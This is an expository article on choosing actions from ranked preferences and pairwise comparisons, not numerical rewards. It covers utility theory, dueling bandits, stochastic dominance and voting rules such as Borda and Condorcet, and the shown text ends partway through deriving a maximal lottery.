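# Choosing Actions by Ranked Preferences Instead of Numerical Reward

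## Rewards, rankings and choosing under uncertainty

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a patient, a firm or a program playing a game. The standard account of choice assigns a number to every outcome and holds that the agent should choose the action whose outcomes have the highest average. An agent using an ordinal method has no such numbers and must choose knowing only, for any two outcomes, which is better or that they are equally good. Much of the interest in ordinal methods comes from the difficulty of finding credible numbers. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) points out that in many applications nobody can easily rate an option on a numerical scale, but crowd workers, for instance, can still say which of two options is better.

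### What a reward number does

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the number is called a reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the user writes the reward function to encourage the behavior they want. Because rewards are numbers, the agent can add them up over time and average them over an action's possible outcomes. Adding them up fixes how much of one outcome makes up for another. If a healed patient counts +1 and a dead one −10, eleven healings outweigh a death, and whoever chose those numbers decided that, perhaps without noticing.

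The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton proposed, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of such a signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what preferences must look like for this to be true. They build on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences over lotteries, a lottery being any set of outcomes with probabilities attached. The theorem has four conditions:

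- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their order.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

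An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose average ranks the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about timing, to derive a reward for single steps from a utility for whole histories.

The theorem starts from a ranking of lotteries, which contains much more information than a ranking of outcomes. Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to slight improvement, and slight improvement to no change. Saying that the two gaps are equally wide means that the patient is indifferent between slight improvement for certain and a coin flip between full recovery and no change. Another patient with the same ranking of outcomes might prefer the coin flip, and a third might refuse it.

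An ordinal scale ranks rewards but does not measure the distances between them. In *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the reward for a step is such a ranked label, numbered from 1 to n. In *Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback* (2018), Xu, Honda and Sugiyama also write their labels as whole numbers, but warn that a sum of them is meaningless; the labels could just as well be "irrelevant", "partially relevant" and "relevant". According to *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation* (2019), an agent therefore cannot simply aggregate ordinal rewards and needs another measure of quality.

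A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. This is harmless when outcomes are certain, because the agent just takes the highest-ranked outcome it can get. Han (2009) observes in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* that it becomes a problem under uncertainty. Rescaling utilities in a way that preserves their order doesn't affect a choice among sure outcomes, but it can change a choice among gambles because their average utilities may shift by different amounts. Numerical rewards also have limits. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a scalar reward can't represent goods that resist comparison or lack a common measure. An ordinal reward still requires goods to be comparable, but it doesn't require a common measure.

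### Terms from decision theory and reinforcement learning

Expected utility is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, write it as

v(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where s runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the probability of a state, f(s) is the outcome of action f in that state, and u is the utility function. A ticket worth 10 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 3.

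In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options, or "arms", and has to discover their payoffs by trying them, like a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. Regret is how much less the learner earns in total than it would have by always choosing the best arm. If one machine pays 0.5 on average and the other pays 0.8, ten pulls on the first machine give an expected regret of 3.

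A Markov decision process adds a changing situation. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In a platform game, the state includes the character's position, the actions are to jump, walk right or stand still, and a jump at the edge of a gap clears it with some probability. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One policy is to always jump at the edge of a gap and otherwise walk right. The usual goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. At a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

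Problems with ordinal rewards still have states, actions and policies, but the rewards cannot be meaningfully averaged, so the usual definitions of "best arm" and regret no longer apply. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021) note in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* that researchers have not agreed on a definition of optimality to replace the highest average.

### Three treatments

Suppose a patient has three treatment options, called Risky, Mild and None. Risky leads to full recovery with probability 0.51 and death with probability 0.49. Mild always leads to a slight improvement, and None always leaves the patient's condition unchanged. From worst to best, the outcomes are death, no change, slight improvement and full recovery.

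Joppen and Fürnkranz use a simpler case, with the outcomes healthy, unchanged and dead, to argue that any numerical reward forces a trade-off between patients healed and patients killed. Numerical rewards force such a trade-off here too, and two numerical codings of the same ranking can recommend different treatments.

An ordinal agent can ask instead how often one treatment turns out better than another. Let X_a be the outcome of action a, and X_b an independently drawn outcome of action b. The pairwise win probability is

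P(a beats b) = P(X_a above X_b) + ½ P(tie).

Counting a tie as half a point has the same effect on average as settling it with a coin toss, and it makes the two probabilities for any pair add up to 1.

Risky beats both Mild and None if the patient recovers, which happens with probability 0.51, and loses to both if the patient dies. Mild beats None with probability 1, since a slight improvement always ranks above no change. The table gives the probability that the row's treatment beats the column's.

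| | Risky | Mild | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Mild | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The diagonal compares a treatment with an independent copy of itself. No two different treatments tie here, but a weak dose that brings slight improvement half the time and no change otherwise would tie with Mild half the time and never win, so it would score 0.25 against Mild. For longer scales, Xu and colleagues take each label and add the probability that b yields a lower label to half the probability that b yields the same one. They multiply this sum by the probability that a yields that label, then add up the products for all labels. The whole table can therefore be computed from each action's outcome distribution, without head-to-head trials.

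The figure of 0.51 for Risky against None stays the same however terrible death is, as long as death is ranked last. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that their basic algorithm, given a choice between treatment and no treatment, picks treatment whenever it succeeds more than half the time, even if patients die in 49 percent of cases. They also build a variant that screens out the deadlier actions before comparing the rest. The table alone doesn't settle the choice, because different rules for reading it pick different treatments.

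### Outcomes as voters

The table looks like an election result because we can reproduce it by counting ballots. The treatments rank Risky, Mild, None if Risky would cure this patient, and Mild, None, Risky if it would kill them. Among 100 equally likely cases, 51 give the first ranking and 49 give the second. If we count each ranking as a ballot, Risky beats both Mild and None by 51 to 49, and Mild beats None by 100 to 0, as in the table.

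The hundred voters above are chance outcomes, but the same count works if they are people, criteria or simulated runs, as when a game-playing program tries out continuations of a position and compares where they end. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for comparing AI systems and illustrates it with a pentathlon, in which the voters are criteria. Three contestants compete in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. There is no sensible way to convert seconds on a bicycle into baskets scored, but each event ranks the contestants, and that ranking can serve as a ballot. Lanctot and colleagues count the events in which one contestant ranks above another, adding half a point for any tie, and dividing by five gives the win probabilities. Voting rules that need only pairwise results can use these probabilities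 directly, while plurality, which counts first places, needs the ballots themselves.

Fargier and Perny had already drawn the parallel for decisions under uncertainty. They study a rule that ranks one action above another when the states in which the first does at least as well are together more likely than the states in which the second does at least as well, and they call it the counterpart of majority rule. Unlike the formula above, their rule compares the two actions in the same state of the world instead of drawing their outcomes independently.

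Comparing actions state by state can give a different result from treating their outcomes as independent draws. One of their examples has three equally likely states and three outcomes, good, middling and bad. Action f yields good, middling, bad in the three states; g yields middling, bad, good; h yields bad, good, middling. In two states out of three, f does better than g, g does better than h, and h does better than f, so the comparisons form a cycle. *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Prade, 2013) gives a similar cycle with six states and compares it to the Condorcet paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With independent draws, the cycle in the three-state example disappears, because all three actions have the same distribution of outcomes and every pair comes out at 0.5. Anyone who fills in such a table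 therefore has to decide whether the two actions' outcomes depend on the same state or are drawn independently. This choice doesn't affect the comparisons between the three treatments, because Mild and None involve no chance.

Voters are also weighted differently depending on whether they are chance outcomes, criteria or people. A chance outcome is weighted by its probability. The evaluator chooses the weight of each criterion, which Lanctot and colleagues count as an advantage of their method. People usually get one vote each, and unlike chance outcomes, they can misreport their preferences.

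### What the agent sees and what it tries to achieve

"Learning from comparisons" can describe the feedback an agent receives or the objective it pursues. Feedback is ordinal when the agent observes only ranked labels or the results of comparisons. An objective is ordinal when success depends only on the order of outcomes, as when the agent tries to win as often as possible. An agent can have ordinal feedback without an ordinal objective, and vice versa.

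*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) describes a web search engine that gets ordinal feedback but has a numerical objective. The engine mixes the results of two ranking methods and observes which method's links the user clicks. Each method has a utility for the user, between 0 and 1, that the engine never observes, yet regret is the shortfall in that utility. Ailon and colleagues describe reward and feedback as decoupled, and they connect the two with an assumption about how people choose. In the main case, the user picks the second option with probability (1 + v − u)/2, where u and v are the utilities of the first and second. If u is 0.9 and v is 0.5, the user picks the second option 30 percent of the time. Because the frequency of the choices depends on the gap between the utilities, the engine can estimate the size of the gap from enough comparisons.

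Without such an assumption, the objective tends to become ordinal too. Yu (2026), in the draft paper *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, finds that a reinforcement learner trained only on comparisons pursues the win rate. In Yu's counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 0, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second action's average reward is −1.1, but it wins nine comparisons in ten, so the learner moves toward it. When outcomes involve no chance, Yu's learner ranks actions by their true values, so the problem comes from uncertainty here as well.

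One method for training language models does the reverse, obtaining numerical rewards but mostly ignoring them. In *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several responses to a prompt, and a second model, the reward model, scores each one. *GOPO* then discards the scores and keeps only their order. The best response gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them, so five responses get 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 however far apart their scores were. Choi and colleagues reason that reward models learn from pairwise comparisons and are more reliable about which response is better than about how much better it is. They still used average reward scores, along with win rates, to evaluate the trained models.

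*Preference learning made easy* (2025) starts from win rate as the proper objective. Win rate is the chance that a judge prefers the model's response to one from a given opponent. The paper also shows that a common form of reward-based training maximizes a transformed win rate if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their hidden rewards.

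Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, dispute that developers should aim for high win rates. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no algorithm with only ordinal data can always select the model the developer most prefers. The proof is consistent with the work of Ailon and colleagues, who assume a known link between utilities and choices, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choices supply one. People choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake close to 100 percent of the time, and they choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice about as often, so a learner that infers importance from choice frequency will treat the two corrections as equally valuable.

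## Testing whether a ranking carries enough information

We can test whether a ranking of outcomes is enough for a decision by giving the outcomes numbers in the ranked order and finding the action with the highest expected utility, then repeating this with different numbers in the same order. If the best action changes, the agent needs to know more than the ranking. The table shows this test for the three treatments, with the outcomes' numbers on the left and the treatments' expected utilities on the right.

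| | Death | No change | Slight improvement | Full recovery | Risky | Mild | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coding | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.51 | **0.70** | 0.60 |
| Second coding | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | **0.51** | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Mild is best under the first coding and Risky under the second. Risky scores 0.51 both times because death and full recovery keep their numbers. Mild beats None under any coding because slight improvement always gets a higher number than no change. The ranking is therefore enough to reject None, but not to choose between Mild and Risky. Mild is better than Risky only if slight improvement lies above 0.51 on a scale from death to full recovery, and the ranking doesn't give its position on that scale.

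### When every coding agrees

Trying two codings can reveal that a ranking is not enough, but trying more can't prove that it is enough, because there are infinitely many. A condition called first-order stochastic dominance covers all codings at once. Action a dominates action b if, for every outcome on the scale, a is at least as likely as b to lead to that outcome or a better one, and for at least one outcome a is more likely to do so.

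To see why this works, number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to n (best) and call their utilities u₁ < u₂ < … < uₙ. Every action yields at least u₁, and each further step up the scale adds the gap between two neighboring utilities. The expected utility of a is therefore

u₁ + Σ (uₖ − uₖ₋₁) · P(a leads to outcome k or better),

where k runs from 2 to n. Subtracting the same expression for b leaves a sum of gaps, each multiplied by a difference between two probabilities. The gaps are positive in every coding. If a dominates b, none of the differences is negative and at least one is positive, so a comes out ahead whatever the gaps are. If b is more likely than a to reach some outcome k, a coding with a huge gap just below k and tiny gaps elsewhere puts b ahead.

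Mild dominates None because both are certain to leave the patient no worse, and only Mild brings an improvement. Neither Mild nor Risky dominates the other, because Mild is more likely to bring at least a slight improvement (1 against 0.51), while Risky is more likely to bring full recovery (0.51 against 0). Even if Risky killed only one patient in a million and cured everyone else, it would not dominate Mild, and Mild would still have the higher expected reward under a coding that put slight improvement at 0.9999999.

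An action that dominates another also has a pairwise win probability above one half against it. But an action can have a win probability above one half without dominating, as Risky does against Mild with 0.51. When an ordinal agent picks a dominant action, no expected-utility maximizer with the same ranking of outcomes would prefer a different one. Many decisions, however, have no dominant action.

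### Games with and without dice

A ranking can be enough even when an agent can't predict its opponent's moves. In minimax search, a program looks ahead through the possible moves and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Each position where the program moves takes the highest value among the positions that can follow, and each position where the opponent moves takes the lowest. *Games and Utility* (MIT course notes, 2012) points out that only the order of the utilities matters in this search if the game is deterministic. The highest or lowest value always belongs to an actual position at the end of the search, and changing the numbers without changing their order leads to the same position.

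One exercise in the notes uses hexapawn, a small game played with chess pawns. A win scores 100 and a loss −100. In an unfinished position, the program adds up the squares of the row numbers its pawns have reached and subtracts a similar sum for the opponent. Raising the score for a win to 1,000 would not change any moves. Using the row numbers without squaring them could change the program's choice of move, because it can change which of two unfinished positions ranks higher.

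In games with dice, the best move can depend on how far apart the positions' values are, as well as on their order. Course slides from the University of Washington (2016) compare a move that leads to 0 or 40 with one that leads to 20 or 30, each with equal probability. The averages are 20 and 25, so the second move is better. Squaring the four values keeps their order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, so the first move becomes better. If an opponent chose the result instead of chance, minimax would compare the worst results, 0 and 20 (or 0 and 400 after squaring), and pick the second move both times. An average usually isn't the value of any position in the tree, so it depends on the distances between values. In a game such as backgammon, the only changes to the values that are sure to preserve every choice are multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant.

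Monte Carlo tree search plays out many partly random continuations of a game and typically judges a move by their average result. Its choices can therefore depend on the distances between outcome values, not just their ranking, even in a deterministic game.

### What a ranking of gambles adds

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's ranking of gambles carries enough information to determine the utilities of the outcomes, except for their zero point and unit, if the ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence and continuity.

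A patient who meets these conditions can work out their own utilities without saying how good any outcome is. The patient assigns 0 to death and 1 to full recovery, then finds the probability p at which they are indifferent between slight improvement for certain and a gamble that brings full recovery with probability p and death otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and p is the utility of slight improvement. The same procedure gives the utility of no change. Independence then lets the patient replace each outcome of a treatment with the equivalent gamble, which turns every treatment into an overall chance of full recovery. If slight improvement has utility 0.7 and no change has utility 0.6, a weak dose that is equally likely to bring either one is as good as a 65 percent chance of full recovery.

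Every answer in this procedure is a comparison, so what an ordinal objective lacks is a ranking of gambles. If that ranking meets the conditions, numbers can be derived from it. For the three treatments, the only missing comparison is the choice between Mild, which gives slight improvement for certain, and Risky, which gives a 51 percent chance of full recovery and a 49 percent chance of death.

A ranking of gambles can also guide an agent when no numbers fit the ranking. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) describes an agent that treats some event as an unacceptable risk. The agent ranks plans that can't lead to the event by their expected utility. It ranks every other plan below them, and the more likely a plan is to lead to the event, the lower it ranks. If the event is death, slight improvement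 is better than any gamble that includes death, however unlikely, and worse than certain recovery. Continuity fails because no mixture of death and recovery is exactly as good as slight improvement. Independence also fails, because the agent prefers slight improvement to no change but is indifferent between them when both come with the same chance of death.

No reward function can express this ranking, yet the agent always has a best policy. Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee one, but Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that adding a weaker form of independence does. Under this condition, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble may turn a preference between them into indifference but never reverse it.

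### The dispute over strength of preference

Joppen and Fürnkranz think it is often better to leave out numerical rewards. Experts usually choose rewards that make their algorithms perform well, and it is hard to defend one choice over another. In a platform game, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search often does not jump over a gap because a few deaths lower the average reward for jumping below the steady reward for standing still. Other researchers have called this behavior cowardly. The ordinal search that Joppen and Fürnkranz propose jumps if jumping turns out better more often than worse.

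They also argue that coding a win as 1 and a loss as −1 is arbitrary and may affect what an agent learns. The recoding test supports this only in part. If a game can only end in a win or a loss, maximizing expected utility means maximizing the chance of winning, for any two numbers that rank a win above a loss. The numbers can still affect particular algorithms, such as one that adds a fixed bonus for trying neglected moves. They also matter if an algorithm discounts later rewards, because delaying a loss then improves the total when the loss is coded as −1 but not when it is coded as 0.

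The choice of numbers matters more when there is a third outcome. Suppose a team can accept a certain draw or take a gamble that wins 40 percent of the time and loses otherwise. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the gamble averages −0.2, so the draw is better. Under soccer's league points of 3, 1 and 0, the gamble averages 1.2, so it is better than the draw, which is worth 1.

Ranking outcomes without numbers still involves a trade-off. A rule to jump whenever jumping wins more than half the comparisons also sets an acceptable number of deaths, and the agent's designer may find that number no easier to defend. Joppen and Fürnkranz designed a variant to avoid deadly treatments, which restores some of the gap between death and other outcomes. Its designer can first merge all outcomes above death, so that only the risk of death counts. The algorithm then drops any action that a statistical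 test finds significantly worse than the best one, and compares the remaining actions on a finer scale. With enough data, such a test would also reject the drug that kills one patient in a million.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that an agent cannot resolve trade-offs properly without knowing how strong the preferences are. In their proof, each of two language models gives the better response to one of two prompts. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their comparisons of responses are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those comparisons must give both developers the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less.

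This proof applies to comparisons of single responses. If the developers compared the two whole models, their answers would differ, just as two patients with the same ranking of outcomes may give different answers about gambles. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries as another way to measure strength of preference. But comparing whole models is slow, and they estimate that an annotator might need weeks to choose between two chatbots.

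Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Money provides a common unit across prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt can't supply. Five annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs of responses and reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than just picking the better one. Whitfill and Slocum then compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses marked better and worse, with their own variant, which trains it on the amounts of money.

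In a simplified test, two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge the models as wholes. The variant favored the model that annotators preferred in 90 percent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 percent. In ordinary training, the two methods gave the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 and 51.1 percent of the time. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the cases by willingness to pay, the variant scored 56.7 percent and DPO 52.8 percent, though DPO did better on style. The weighted result shows that the training had its intended effect, but the weights come from the same kind of judgment that the variant was trained on. The annotators also never paid anything, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to them.

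Another option is to estimate strength of preference from how often people choose one item over another. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, assume that a person adds random noise to each item's hidden utility and picks the item with the higher total. The chance of picking the better item grows with the gap between the utilities, at a rate that depends on the noise. Suppose people prefer A to B 76 percent of the time and C to D 99.9 percent of the time. The utility gap between C and D is about 6.0 times the gap between A and B under the Bradley–Terry model, but about 4.4 times if the noise follows a normal distribution. Alovisetti and colleagues need only an upper limit on the variance of the noise to recover the order of the items, provided the noise distribution belongs to a broad family that includes the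 normal.

### Whether people compare more reliably than they score

Alovisetti and colleagues justify collecting comparisons with the common argument that people struggle to give numerical scores but can reliably put things in order. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* with 15 experts on Chinese painting. The experts judged 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, once by scoring each painting from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. The team measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges produce the same ranking and 0 when they don't agree at all. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

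Each expert made 612 comparisons per quality but gave only 50 scores, which could explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments. They still needed the scores, because comparisons within one type of painting provide no common scale across types. Two methods of converting the comparisons into scores gave results that differed by 0.157 points on average when both used ratings with high agreement as fixed points, and by 0.282 when neither did.

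Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators chose which of two captions fit its image better and agreed with each other 95 percent of the time. In many pairs, the two captions already had very different quality ratings, so the choice was often easy.

Studies of machine translation give comparisons less support. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Different people agreed about equally well whether they compared translations (0.24) or scored them on a five-point scale (0.23). Adjusting for each person's habit of scoring high or low raised the figure for scores to 0.28. People were more consistent with their own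 earlier judgments when comparing (0.51) than when scoring (0.40). After unreliable data was removed, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports higher agreement between raters for scores (0.51) than for comparisons (0.39). Some of that gap may come from the cleaning, which removed inconsistent raters from the scores but disputed translations from the comparisons.

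A comparison carries less information than a score, even where it is more reliable. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that a comparison gives one of two answers, while a score on a fine scale can take 100 values. In its experiments, a single score was often much noisier than a single comparison, but comparisons led to more accurate estimates only when their noise was low enough.

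People may also judge different things in the two tasks. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored language model responses from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. Although both tasks used numerical scores, the orderings they implied disagreed in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. The paper suggests that annotators pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses side by side.

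## Choosing a rule that picks the best action from comparisons

When no action dominates all the others, an agent needs a rule for turning comparisons into a choice. Among the three treatments, Risky beats each of the others with probability 0.51, and Mild always beats None. Whether Risky or Mild is best depends on whether a good action must beat every other action, do well against the others on average, or bring an acceptable outcome often enough. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) trace part of the disagreement over these criteria to the 18th century, when the Chevalier de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disputed how to pick the winner of an election.

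### Borda and other positional scoring rules

An action's Borda score is its average pairwise win probability against the other available actions. With K actions, it is

B(a) = Σ P(a beats b) / (K − 1),

where b runs over every action except a. Risky scores (0.51 + 0.51)/2 = 0.51, Mild scores (0.49 + 1.00)/2 = 0.745, and None scores (0.49 + 0.00)/2 = 0.245, so Mild is the Borda winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, describe the Borda winner as the action most likely to win against a randomly chosen opponent. Mild loses narrowly to Risky but makes up for it with a certain win over None, which Risky beats only slightly more than half the time.

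In an election with three candidates, Borda's rule gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last. Of the hundred ballots on the treatments, 51 rank them Risky, Mild, None and 49 rank them Mild, None, Risky. Risky gets 102 points, Mild 149 and None 49. A treatment earns one point for each rival ranked below it on a ballot. It is compared with two rivals on each of the hundred ballots, so dividing its points by 200 gives its Borda score again.

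Other positional scoring rules space the points differently. Suppose a first place is worth 1, a last place 0 and a second place some number s from 0 to 1. Borda's rule sets s at one half. Plurality sets it at 0 and counts only first places, while antiplurality sets it at 1 and counts how often an action avoids last place. Risky gets 51 points for any s, and Mild gets 49 + 51s. Mild is ahead when s exceeds 2/51 (about 0.04), so plurality picks Risky but almost every other scoring rule picks Mild.

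For a fixed set of actions, picking the Borda winner is the same as maximizing expected utility with a particular choice of utilities. An outcome's utility is the chance that it beats the result of an action drawn at random from the set, counting a tie as half. The draw includes the action being evaluated, which adds the same half point to every action's total and so doesn't affect their order. Slight improvement beats Risky's result with probability 0.49, ties with Mild's and always beats None's, so its utility is (0.49 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or about 0.66. If we rescale the utilities so that death is 0 and full recovery is 1, no change is about 0.30 and slight improvement is about 0.70. Mild wins because it overtakes Risky once the utility of slight improvement is above 0.51.

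An agent that uses Borda scores therefore assigns a number to how much better one outcome is than another. The number comes from how often each outcome occurs among the available actions, not from how the patient feels about death, and it would be different if None were not an option.

### Condorcet and Copeland winners

A Condorcet winner is an action a for which P(a beats b) > ½ for every other action b. Risky is the Condorcet winner among the treatments because it beats each of the other two with probability 0.51, and any probability above ½ is enough. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, since two would have to beat each other. An action that wins or ties every comparison is a weak Condorcet winner, and there can be several.

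The Copeland score replaces the requirement to beat every other action with a count:

C(a) = the number of actions b for which P(a beats b) > ½.

Risky scores 2, Mild 1 and None 0, so Risky is the Copeland winner too. A Condorcet winner always has the highest Copeland score, because it beats all K − 1 rivals and each rival loses at least once. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the Copeland winner, which beats the most actions, from the Borda winner, which beats other actions by the most.

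If comparisons can end in ties, the rule must specify how to score them. In *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023), an action gets one point for each rival it is most likely to beat and half a point for each rival it is most likely to tie. Counting every tie as half a win can give a different score. Suppose an action wins 40 percent of its comparisons with a rival, ties 45 percent and loses 15 percent. Under the paper's rule, it gets half a point because a tie is the most likely result. If ties count as half wins, its win probability is 0.625, so it gets a full point.

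Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that Copeland scores are sensitive to small errors when a win probability is close to one half. If Risky cured 49 percent of patients instead of 51, its Copeland score would fall from 2 to 0 and it would rank below None, while its Borda score would fall only from 0.51 to 0.49. One remedy they describe is to ignore wins by less than a chosen margin. At a margin of 0.05, the only win left among the treatments is Mild's over None, and we can no longer tell from the comparisons whether Risky or Mild is better.

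### Quantiles

The q-quantile of an action is the lowest outcome on the scale for which the chance of getting that outcome or a worse one is at least q:

Q(a) = min { x : P(X_a ≤ x) ≥ q }.

*Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) defines the best action as the one with the highest q-quantile. If we lined up a hundred typical patients from the worst result to the best, the 0.25-quantile would be the 25th patient's result and the median would be the 50th's. Under Risky, the 25th patient dies and the 50th recovers fully. Every patient improves slightly under Mild and stays the same under None. Risky is best by the median, and Mild is best by the 0.25-quantile. The best action changes from Mild to Risky as q rises past 0.49, the share of patients that Risky kills.

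When q falls exactly on such a boundary, the quantile depends on the definition. If Risky cured exactly half its patients, its median would be death under the formula above, but full recovery would be equally valid. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) therefore distinguishes a lower quantile function from an upper one.

Ranking actions by a quantile never produces a cycle, because each action gets a fixed place on the outcome scale without reference to the other actions. However, a quantile ignores the outcome distribution everywhere except at the chosen point. Xu and colleagues give the example of two medicines that both cause no side effect in 99.5 percent of patients. Medicine A causes moderate side effects in 0.3 percent and severe ones in 0.2 percent, and medicine B has these two figures reversed. A is plainly better,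 but only a q above 0.002 and no higher than 0.003 separates them, and nobody could choose such a q without already knowing the probabilities. Pairwise comparison needs no such setting and favors A, but A's win probability is only about 0.5000025, which is too close to one half for an ordinary trial to detect the difference.

### A cycle of three dice

The treatments have a Condorcet winner, but many sets of actions do not. Take three dice, each with three equally likely results:

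- A shows 2, 4 or 9.
- B shows 1, 6 or 8.
- C shows 3, 5 or 7.

Suppose action A gives 9, 4 or 2, B gives 8, 6 or 1, and C gives 7, 5 or 3. Each action's three results are equally likely and drawn independently, and the numbers show only which results the agent prefers, with higher being better. A beats B with probability 5/9, because its 9 beats all three of B's results and its 4 and 2 each beat only the 1. B beats C with the same probability, because its 8 beats all three of C's results and its 6 beats two. C also beats A with probability 5/9, because its 7 and 5 each beat two of A's results and its 3 beats one. This cycle arises from independent draws, whereas Fargier and Perny's cycle of three actions disappeared when the draws were independent.

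Each die beats one rival and loses to the other, so none is a Condorcet winner. All three have a Copeland score of 1 and a Borda score of (5/9 + 4/9)/2 = 0.5. Treating their numbers as rewards also gives a tie, because each die averages 5.

Quantiles separate the dice, but which die they pick depends entirely on q. C has the best lowest result, B the best middle result and A the best highest result. A q of up to one third therefore picks C, a q above that and up to two thirds picks B, and anything higher picks A. Positional scoring rules other than Borda's can also separate the dice. If we roll all three dice together, A and B each come first in 10 of the 27 combinations and last in 10, while C comes first in 7 and last in 7. Plurality therefore ties A and B, and antiplurality picks C.

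### Deriving the maximal lottery

An agent facing such a cycle can choose at random. To find suitable probabilities, imagine a game in which two players each name an action without knowing the other's choice. The game then draws an outcome for each action, and the player with the worse outcome pays one unit to the other. If the first player names a and the second names b, the first player's expected payoff is

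M(a, b) = P(a beats b) − P(b beats a).

One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, since both players have the same options and M(b, a) = −M(a, b).

A player may also name actions at random, choosing each action a with probability p(a). A maximal lottery is a set of such probabilities for which

Σ p(a) · M(a, b) ≥ 0 for every action b.

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against any action the opponent names. Dudík and colleagues call it the von Neumann winner, because its existence follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The theorem states that every zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value v: the first player has a strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v, and the second player has one that keeps the first player's expected payoff to at most v. In a symmetric game, both players can guarantee the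 same expected payoff. Their payoffs add up to zero, so neither can guarantee more than zero, and v must be 0. The first player's best strategy is therefore a maximal lottery. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) uses the win probabilities as payoffs, which makes the value one half and leaves the best strategies unchanged.

For the dice, M is 1/9 for a die against the one it usually beats and −1/9 for a die against the one it usually loses to. The definition then gives three conditions:

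- Against A, the lottery needs p(C) ≥ p(B).
- Against B, it needs p(A) ≥ p(C).
- Against C, it needs p(B) ≥ p(A).

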